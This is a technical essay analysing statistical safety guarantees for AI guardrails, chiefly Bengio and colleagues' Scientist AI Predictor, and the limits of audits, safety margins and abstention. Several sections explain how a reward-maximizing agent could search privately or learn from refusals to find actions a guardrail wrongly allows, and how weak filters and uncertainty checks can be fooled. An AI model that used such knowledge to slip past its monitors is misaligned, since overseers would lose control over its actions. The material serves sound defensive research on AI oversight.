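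The ratio also has to hold after every update. If the probability that it ever fails is β, the guarantee drops to 1 − δ − β. If failures were independent, a network that violates the ratio on 0.1% of data sets would have a 95% probability of violating it at least once in 3,000 updates. The derivation also assumes exact harm probabilities under each hypothesis. If a network estimates these too, and its estimates are too low, the bound can be too low.

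### Missing, spurious and inaccurate hypotheses

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* divides the errors of a learned posterior into three types. The network may miss a plausible hypothesis, include an implausible one, or have the right hypotheses with slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio considers missing hypotheses the "really serious danger", because drawing samples from the network does not reveal them. Implausible hypotheses worry him less, since the correct hypothesis would still be in the set and they could only make the guardrail more cautious. He expects further training to fix inaccurate probabilities, and suggests using the training error to put confidence intervals around them.

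The ratio condition supports his concern about missing hypotheses, for which c is very large or infinite. But the other errors can also be dangerous for a plausible set. In the table above, the network has all the right hypotheses, and only their probabilities are wrong. A spurious hypothesis can cause the same failure by taking weight from the others. If a false hypothesis that predicts no harm received half of the weight, C's posterior would fall from 5% to 2.5%. At α = 0.04, C would drop out of the plausible set and the bound would again be 2%.

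To find missing hypotheses, Bengio proposes sampling from a second, more exploratory model as well as from the network. If the user can compute prior times likelihood for the proposed hypotheses, they can check self-consistency, which requires the ratio of that product to the network's probability to be the same for every hypothesis. In the example, the ratios are proportional to 0.96 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C, so the network understates C. This check can't detect a hypothesis that neither model proposes.

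He also suggests making the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed too. This would help with known dangers, but the network could still give a known theory too little weight.

### Predictor, Explainer and guardrail

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe the Scientist AI, a system whose hypotheses are sentences. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing it. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the exact posterior probability Pₙ(y | x) given a fixed set of n records. Most of the records state that some source made a claim, so the Predictor can treat the claim as evidence without assuming it is true.

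The Predictor can answer directly or use the Explainer, a trained model that proposes other statements that might help explain the answer. For a proposed statement z, the Predictor estimates how likely z is and how likely y would be if z were true or false. The system then averages the two cases:

Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose hypothesis A has a 70% probability of being true, and an action has a 0.1% probability of causing harm if A is true and an 11.7% probability if A is false. The overall probability of harm is then 70% × 0.1% + 30% × 11.7%, or 3.6%. If the Predictor fails to account for C when estimating the risk of harm if A is false, it might output 2% instead of 11.7%, and the overall estimate would be only 0.7%. The Explainer could prevent this by proposing C explicitly.

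With exact probabilities, the direct answer equals the average over z by the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier language models, which have had no training of this kind, satisfy the same law when they have to infer z from evidence. As with other coherence checks, agreement would not show that the answer is right.

The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, so its decisions are sensitive to relative errors. Suppose the exact harm probability is 1% with release and 0.1% without, so release raises the log-odds by 2.3. If the Predictor estimates the first probability as 0.2%, the increase appears to be only 0.7. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would then release the answer because of an error of less than one percentage point.

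### Epistemic caution and safety margins

Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to rule out confident mistakes. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if the Predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that same endpoint. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use approaches zero as training continues.

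The error in the instrument example is a failure at ρ = 5%, because the network's 2.3% is below 2.5% and the exact 7.9% is above 5%. It isn't a failure at 10%, because the exact probability is below 10%, or at 1%, because the network's probability is above 0.5%. In general, an understatement is a failure at some level if the exact probability is more than twice the reported one. For rare harms, that level is very low. If harm begins at θ = 3, the network gives 0.003% instead of 0.23%, which is a failure only at levels between about 0.006% and 0.23%.

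Bengio and colleagues derive epistemic caution by assuming that an error limit e and the share of queries with errors above it both approach zero during training. Every failure at level ρ involves an error of more than ρ/2, so failures become rare once e is below ρ/2.

The proof is correct, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Only the exact posterior minimizes the training objective, but a finite network may not reach it. The assumption also doesn't specify how quickly e shrinks. To keep failures to 0.01%, e would have to be below 0.005 percentage points.

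The same assumption supports a safety margin. If the Predictor's harm probability is within e of the exact one, a guardrail with a 5% threshold can allow any action with a reported probability below 5% − e. For example, if e is two percentage points, the cutoff is 3%. In the instrument example, the error is 5.6 points, so a valid margin would exceed the threshold and the guardrail could not allow anything.

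The user has to know e to set this margin. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to reduce e but leave measuring it to future work. Because the margin is additive, the bound can't certify that a risk is smaller than e.

The margin holds for only a share 1 − β of queries. If β is 1% and 1% of the proposed actions are dangerous, the guarantee can hold even if the guardrail allows every dangerous action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "distributional" and that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails in previously untested conditions. They suggest more conservative intervals for safety-critical uses, but a user still needs some evidence about the error to decide how wide to make them.

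### Asking the Predictor about its own posterior

A user could also ask the Predictor whether the exact posterior probability of harm is below 5%. The prior and the data determine the answer, even if the harm itself is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with sufficient training, the Predictor would answer such questions correctly. Until then, a probability between 0 and 1 would express its uncertainty about a calculation it can't complete. If it gave the statement "the posterior probability is below 5%" a probability of only 80%, a cautious guardrail could block the action.

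But the same network answers both questions. A Predictor that wrongly gives harm a probability of 2.3% may also assign 99% probability to the exact value being below 5%, so the two answers can be consistent and both wrong. To trust the second answer, the user has to assume that the Predictor has converged on questions about its posterior, which is the assumption they wanted to check.

Independent calculations could reduce this circularity. In the instrument example, interval arithmetic proves that the harm probability is at least 5.4%, so the statement that it is below 5% is false. The records that train the Predictor may include the results of computations, so developers could add many such facts and hold others back for testing. These tests would show whether the Predictor can detect its own errors on problems small enough to solve. They would be weaker evidence about questions whose answers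 nobody can compute.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. For a harmful event H, Bengio and colleagues compare using the Predictor behind its guardrail with always withholding answers. They call the Predictor dangerous if using it raises the log-odds of H under the exact posterior by more than a set limit.

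They group Predictors with similar training losses into loss bands and define two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell, because this probability is an average of the dangerous shares in the different bands, and none of these shares exceeds that product. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous and training raises that share by at most a factor of 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

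The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on the size of the two factors. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. Experiments could refute a claim that R_shell is small, but they could not establish it on their own.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where serious harm requires wrong safety judgements on 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

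An appendix gives a similar geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension per query. Harm requires an unusually large share of the vector's squared length to lie in the dimensions that matter. If the vector's direction is random and 10,000 of a million queries matter, that share is 1% on average, and the probability that it reaches 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁰.

These numbers may not be very informative about trained networks, whose errors often have a common cause. The narrow network in the instrument example makes the same error at every reading. If 1% of Predictors had a single fault that caused all 10,000 wrong judgements about the chatbot, the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions shared by many Predictors with similar losses.

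One fault that seems to require no coordination is a Predictor assigning harm the same probability whether or not the system releases a reply. Such a Predictor never triggers the guardrail, even if that probability is 50%, so the guardrail would let every harmful reply through. Networks that start with nearly constant outputs could therefore make R_shell large in the bands where training begins.

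The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after its answers are released, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Dangerous errors could still become more common for other reasons. For example, if errors about rare harms barely affect the loss, training will do little to correct them. To address this, the design requires the training objective to give safety questions a minimum weight, but it does not specify what weight would be enough.

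Even a guardrail that uses the exact posterior may be inadequate over many queries. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the system always withholds its answers, and each of 100 released answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Each increase may be acceptable on its own, but together they would raise the probability to about 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore make a separate assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. Under that assumption, they argue that the system becomes safe as the Predictor converges, without needing the two factors. This result holds only in the limit and does not establish how much training is enough.

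The safety argument excludes honest mistakes, including uncoordinated errors caused by too little computation as well as too little data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, also excludes "one-off honest mistakes" and says the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The error in the instrument example is such a mistake. If a single wrong approval could cause H, the inequality would still hold, but there would be no reason to expect R_shell to be small.

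### No density and no simulator for the world

To bound honest mistakes, a user would need some of what makes error checks possible for ordinary amortized inference, but most of it is unavailable when the hypotheses are sentences about the world.

Evaluating the joint density would require the prior and likelihood of each hypothesis. In the formal model of Bengio and colleagues, a complete hypothesis is a program that describes how everything in the world causes everything else, and shorter programs have a higher prior. A sentence such as "this compound is toxic" is true under many of these programs and false under many others. Computing its posterior would require summing the weights of all these programs, and each weight depends on the probability of the entire data set. Nobody can compute this sum, so there are no exact importance weights or ELBO for the sentence, and the user can't measure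 c. A slow reference sampler such as MCMC would normally need the same joint density.

A simulator would have to draw a world from the prior and then produce the books, measurements and conversations that world would contain. Without such a simulator, the user can't generate the test cases that simulation-based calibration, local tests and simulated conformal correction require.

The Predictor could itself estimate the missing prior and likelihood, but this would have the same weakness as self-consistency with a learned likelihood. The Explainer's averages aren't an independent check either, because the Predictor supplies every probability in them.

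Developers can check the Predictor against true outcomes for some statements, such as forecasts of events that have since happened, but these checks do not give the exact posterior for a new question. Developers could also build small artificial worlds with known rules, train the same kind of Predictor on records from them, and compare its answers with exact posteriors. They could then measure c in those worlds, but they would have to assume that c is no larger in the real world.

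Bengio and colleagues respond in an appendix to the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite. They say their accuracy guarantees are asymptotic, as is standard in learning theory, and apply with enough data and computation. They expect the Explainer to reduce the remaining error, and they recommend using conservative thresholds and withholding answers when uncertainty is large.

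These are sensible precautions, but they don't provide a bound for a finite Predictor. Averaging over more of the Explainer's proposals reduces sampling noise but can leave a bias they share unchanged. Choosing a conservative threshold requires some estimate of the error. Withholding uncertain answers works only if the Predictor is uncertain when it is wrong, and in the instrument example the network is too confident.

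Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that approximation errors show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty. However, the average loss can be low even when the error on one query is large. They propose, as future work, an explicit estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimate. If that estimator were another network, its errors would also need checking.

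## Audits, abstention and queries chosen by an optimizer

A user who cannot bound the error of every answer can still run an amortized system cautiously by checking each of the network's fast answers, using a slower method to recompute any that fail the check, and abstaining if the slower method fails too. Random audits can estimate how often wrong answers get through. These estimates assume that later queries resemble the audited ones, which may be false if an agent searches for actions that the guardrail will allow.

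### Fast answers with a slower fallback

The workflow of Li and colleagues starts with the network's own answer, subject to the distance check with its 5% false-alarm rate, then moves to reweighting and finally to MCMC. A reweighted answer passes if the tail statistic k is at most 0.7. The MCMC stage runs 2,048 short chains in parallel, starting from the network's draws, and its answer passes if a statistic that compares the chains indicates convergence.

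Li and colleagues tried the workflow on four problems. The table shows the share of data sets that each stage resolved and the total computing time, including training. The last column gives their estimate of the time needed to run MCMC on every data set.

| Problem | Data sets | Network alone | Reweighting | MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow (minutes) | MCMC only (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
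| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 | 85 |
| Regression with yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 659 | 11,594 |

The workflow took about half a day in total instead of ten days. Most of that time went to the few hard cases. In the decision problem, MCMC ran on 4.5% of the data sets but took 80% of the time.

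The first stage resolved few of the extreme-value data sets because Li and colleagues deliberately drew the parameters from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The regression data sets came from the training distribution, so the check flagged about 5% of them, as designed, and the answers it rejected were generally good.

Li and colleagues also compared the answers for up to 100 data sets from each stage with those from a carefully tuned MCMC sampler. Answers accepted at the first stage were less accurate than those from the later stages, though still good for most data sets. But some data sets close to the training data had poor posteriors, so Li and colleagues suggest sending every data set to the second stage in high-stakes uses. At the speed they measured, reweighting all 15,000 data sets in the decision problem would take about eight hours, compared with 193 hours for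 MCMC.

For unresolved data sets, Li and colleagues recommend longer runs or a revised model. A guardrail that must decide immediately would abstain, by blocking the action or referring it to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the check singles out wrong answers. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of queries, and the check removes 5% of queries, including three quarters of the wrong ones. About 0.5% of the remaining answers are then wrong. If the check were unrelated to the errors, 2% of the remaining answers would still be wrong, however often the system abstained. Abstaining must also be safe, which it would not be for a system landing an aircraft.

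### Inputs unlike the training data

The distance check tests one data set at a time. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed a related test that can also compare a group of data sets with the simulations. They train the network so that its summaries of simulated data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the summaries of real data differ from that distribution by more than chance would explain, the test flags the data. It has little power when there are very few data sets, although five were enough to detect a wrong model of COVID-19 outbreaks.

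The choice of summaries determines which faults the test can detect. A feature of the data that the summaries discard can affect neither the test nor the network's estimate. In one experiment, a network estimated the two means of a Gaussian from 100 observations. With two summary values, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong noise variance and contaminated data. With four values, it detected all three faults, but the wrong variance and the contamination caused larger errors in the posterior means than with two.

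In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the reaction times in a decision task with unusually fast or slow ones. The network's posteriors closely matched MCMC on clean data but differed considerably on the contaminated data. They warn that such posteriors can look legitimate, so their test examines the data summaries instead.

In the worked example, if an instrument read one unit too low, a check on single readings would flag only 11% of them, up from 5%. If each reading came from a new θ drawn from the prior, a test on the average of five readings would detect the shift about 35% of the time, and a test on 100 readings almost always.

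Reweighting and MCMC need a likelihood. When none is available, Kühmichel and colleagues suggest adapting the inference to the flagged data set. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) describes one such method, which simulates a new training set resembling the observed data and retrains the network on it. This takes time, and the new answer has no stronger guarantee than the old one.

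### Slow methods that contain a network

A slower method can also inherit errors from a network. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) divide a large model's parameters into blocks, such as one for each school in a study of test scores. A Markov chain repeatedly updates each block given the current values of the others. Networks make the updates that would be slow to compute, and conventional methods make the rest. The chain accepts every draw from a network without correcting it, so running the chain longer does not remove the networks' errors.

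Stevenson and colleagues prove a bound on these errors. Let D be the sum of the KL divergences from the exact updates to the learned ones, averaged over the true posterior for the data at hand. A sweep updates every block once. If the chain starts from the true posterior p and has distribution q after t sweeps, then

KL(p || q) ≤ t × D

Pinsker's inequality then gives

TV(p, q) ≤ √(t × D / 2)

One of their runs had 1,750 sweeps. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point in a harm probability after that many sweeps, D would have to be about a ten-millionth of a nat. The user also normally can't compute D, because it is an average over the true posterior.

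A small D does not guarantee accuracy in the long run. Stevenson and colleagues construct a case with two parameters, each either 0 or 1. The learned update is wrong only when the second parameter is 1, which is rare under the true posterior, but a chain that reaches this value seldom leaves it. In one version, D is 0.077 nats, less than the narrow network's inference gap. The true posterior probability that both parameters are 0 is 98%, but the chain eventually puts it at only 2%. If harm occurred when both were 0, a guardrail that relied on this chain would allow an action that is almost certain to cause harm.

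The practical results were much better than this. Stevenson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the method's draws from exact ones. For the study of test scores, which has 21,757 parameters, the classifier was right 50.8% of the time on the global parameters (guessing would give 50%) and 76.4% on all parameters. For a model of bicycle hire at 200 stations, the figures were 62% and 100%. The posterior medians still agreed closely with the reference in both cases. The method was more than three times as efficient as standard MCMC on the larger bicycle models, but exact sampling was ten times faster for the test scores, where formulas for the updates exist.

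### How many audits a claim needs

The earlier example of 300 audits without a failure extends to any number n of random queries that an auditor recomputes with a trusted slow sampler. If the failure rate is f, the probability of a clean audit is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on f with 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An audit of 3,000 queries that finds no failures therefore certifies a failure rate below 0.1%, and certifying a rate below one in a million takes three million queries. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. MCMC takes an estimated average of 46 seconds per data set in the decision problem, so auditing 3,000 queries would take 39 hours, and auditing three million would take more than four years.

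The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues treat a posterior as good if its total variation distance from the reference, averaged over the individual parameters, is below 0.2. For the narrow network in the worked example, this distance is 0.166 at every reading, so the network would pass any number of such audits. But a guardrail with a 5% threshold would wrongly allow the action for readings between 1.67 and 2.36, which make up 7% of queries. If the auditor counted wrong decisions as failures instead, about 40 audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

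The reference should also be independent of the network. Starting MCMC from the network's draws usually saves time, but if the network has missed a harmful mode, every chain may start in the main mode and stay there. The chains would then agree, and the audit would wrongly record the network's answer as correct. Widely spread starting points reduce this risk.

### When no exact sampler exists

Without a trusted sampler, an auditor can only test parts of the claim, for example on a smaller version of the problem. Stevenson and colleagues could not complete a standard MCMC run for all 1,427 bicycle stations, so they compared the methods on subsets of up to 200. An auditor who relies on such a comparison has to assume that the errors do not grow with the size of the model.

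Another option is to use simulated cases with known parameters. Stevenson and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated data sets from a model of decision-making without a known likelihood, and the chains failed to converge properly in three. They also recommend starting a chain at the parameters that generated each simulated data set and running it for one or more sweeps. If every update is exact, the joint distribution of parameters and data stays the same, so a systematic change in the means or variances reveals an error. A chain that never moved would also pass this check.

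An auditor can also count how often the actions allowed by the guardrail cause harm. If 3,000 allowed actions cause no harm, the average harm probability of allowed actions is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This result requires no posterior, but the average can hide wrong decisions about individual actions. In the worked example, the actions allowed by the narrow network have an average harm probability of 1.2%, well below the 5% threshold, yet 7.4% of these actions exceed the threshold. Outside a simulator, counting harm also means letting some harm happen.

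### Searching for an error

Every limit from an audit assumes that audited and deployed queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous but wrongly judged safe, and an agent examines 10,000 independent candidates for one that passes. The probability that at least one of them is such an error is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 1,000 candidates, the probability that at least one is an error is 9.5%, and with 100,000, it is almost 100%. An agent that chose at random among the actions that pass would still select an error only about once in 10,000 times. But if dangerous actions earn the highest reward, as in the exploding bandit, an agent that maximizes reward will tend to select an error whenever it finds one.

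An audit that finds no errors in n cases gives little protection against a search through n candidates. The failure rate could still be 3/n, and at that rate the search would include at least one error 95% of the time.

Researchers who design molecules with the help of a predictive model face the same problem. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced the term "feedback covariate shift" for cases where a model's predictions influence the data it is later applied to. This breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees rely on. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), the shift is expected to worsen with more optimization. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that choosing the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk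 has been underestimated.

Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs may not stop an agent from finding inputs that cause errors, because it can search for ones that also appear familiar. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that even fairly simple attacks could mislead Bayesian neural networks, including those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the most accurate inference methods available. The attacks also misled checks that use the networks' uncertainty to detect manipulated inputs. Better posterior inference alone would therefore probably not solve the problem. More generally, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a filter much weaker than the system it screens can't always distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

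### Accounting for search

The simplest response is to count the candidates. If the agent examines N of them, the probability of finding an error is at most N times the error rate, even if the candidates are not independent. To keep this bound at or below 5% for 10,000 candidates, the error rate must be at most five in a million, which takes about 600,000 audits with no errors to certify. The guardrail can count the proposals it blocks, but an agent with a good model of the guardrail could search privately and submit only the action it expects to pass. The bound also assumes that the agent draws its candidates from the audited distribution, so an agent that learns from each refusal could find an error much sooner.

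Another response is to use a safety margin that grows with the number of candidates searched. Suppose the guardrail's estimates of harm probabilities have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table shows the margin that covers the largest underestimate among all candidates with 95% probability, and the highest estimate that a guardrail with a 5% threshold could then allow.

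| Candidates | Margin (percentage points) | Highest estimate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | None |

The margin grows slowly because large Gaussian errors are very rare. A network's errors may have heavier tails, and the margin would then have to grow faster.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, apply this idea to a finite set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They estimate each policy's risk from past data and define T as the largest amount by which any estimate is too low. If a margin m is at least T, every policy's true risk is at most its estimate plus m, so the agent can choose any policy for which this sum is below the permitted risk. If T exceeds m with probability at most δ, the chosen policy is safe with probability at least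 1 − δ. Controlling the error for each policy separately would not be enough, because the agent might choose the one whose risk is underestimated.

T depends on the unknown true risks, so Guo and colleagues approximate its distribution with a bootstrap, which repeatedly multiplies each observation's contribution by a random Gaussian weight. The guarantee for this version holds only in the limit of infinite data. The method also needs a fallback policy known to be safe, and it limits a policy's average risk, not the risk of each action.

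Prinster and colleagues limit the search itself by requiring that the new policy never choose an action more than β times as often as a safe policy whose behaviour is known. If the safe policy causes harm in 0.1% of cases and β is 10, the new policy does so in at most 1%. The argument is the same as for a cap on p/q, but here the user can enforce the cap because both policies' action probabilities are known. An agent that draws N candidates from the safe policy and picks one satisfies the cap with β = N, so such a search can multiply the rate of harm by at most N.

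Their method uses data from the safe policy to choose β for a given level of risk, then enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposals. The guarantee holds with a finite amount of data, but it covers only the average risk and assumes that the environment does not change. The cap also rules out any action that the safe policy never takes, even a harmless one.

Auditors can also sample from the actions that the agent submits after its search and that the guardrail allows. The 3/n limit then applies to those actions, including the effects of any private search. If the agent later searches harder or learns from the audit results, the limit no longer applies and the auditor has to start again with new samples.
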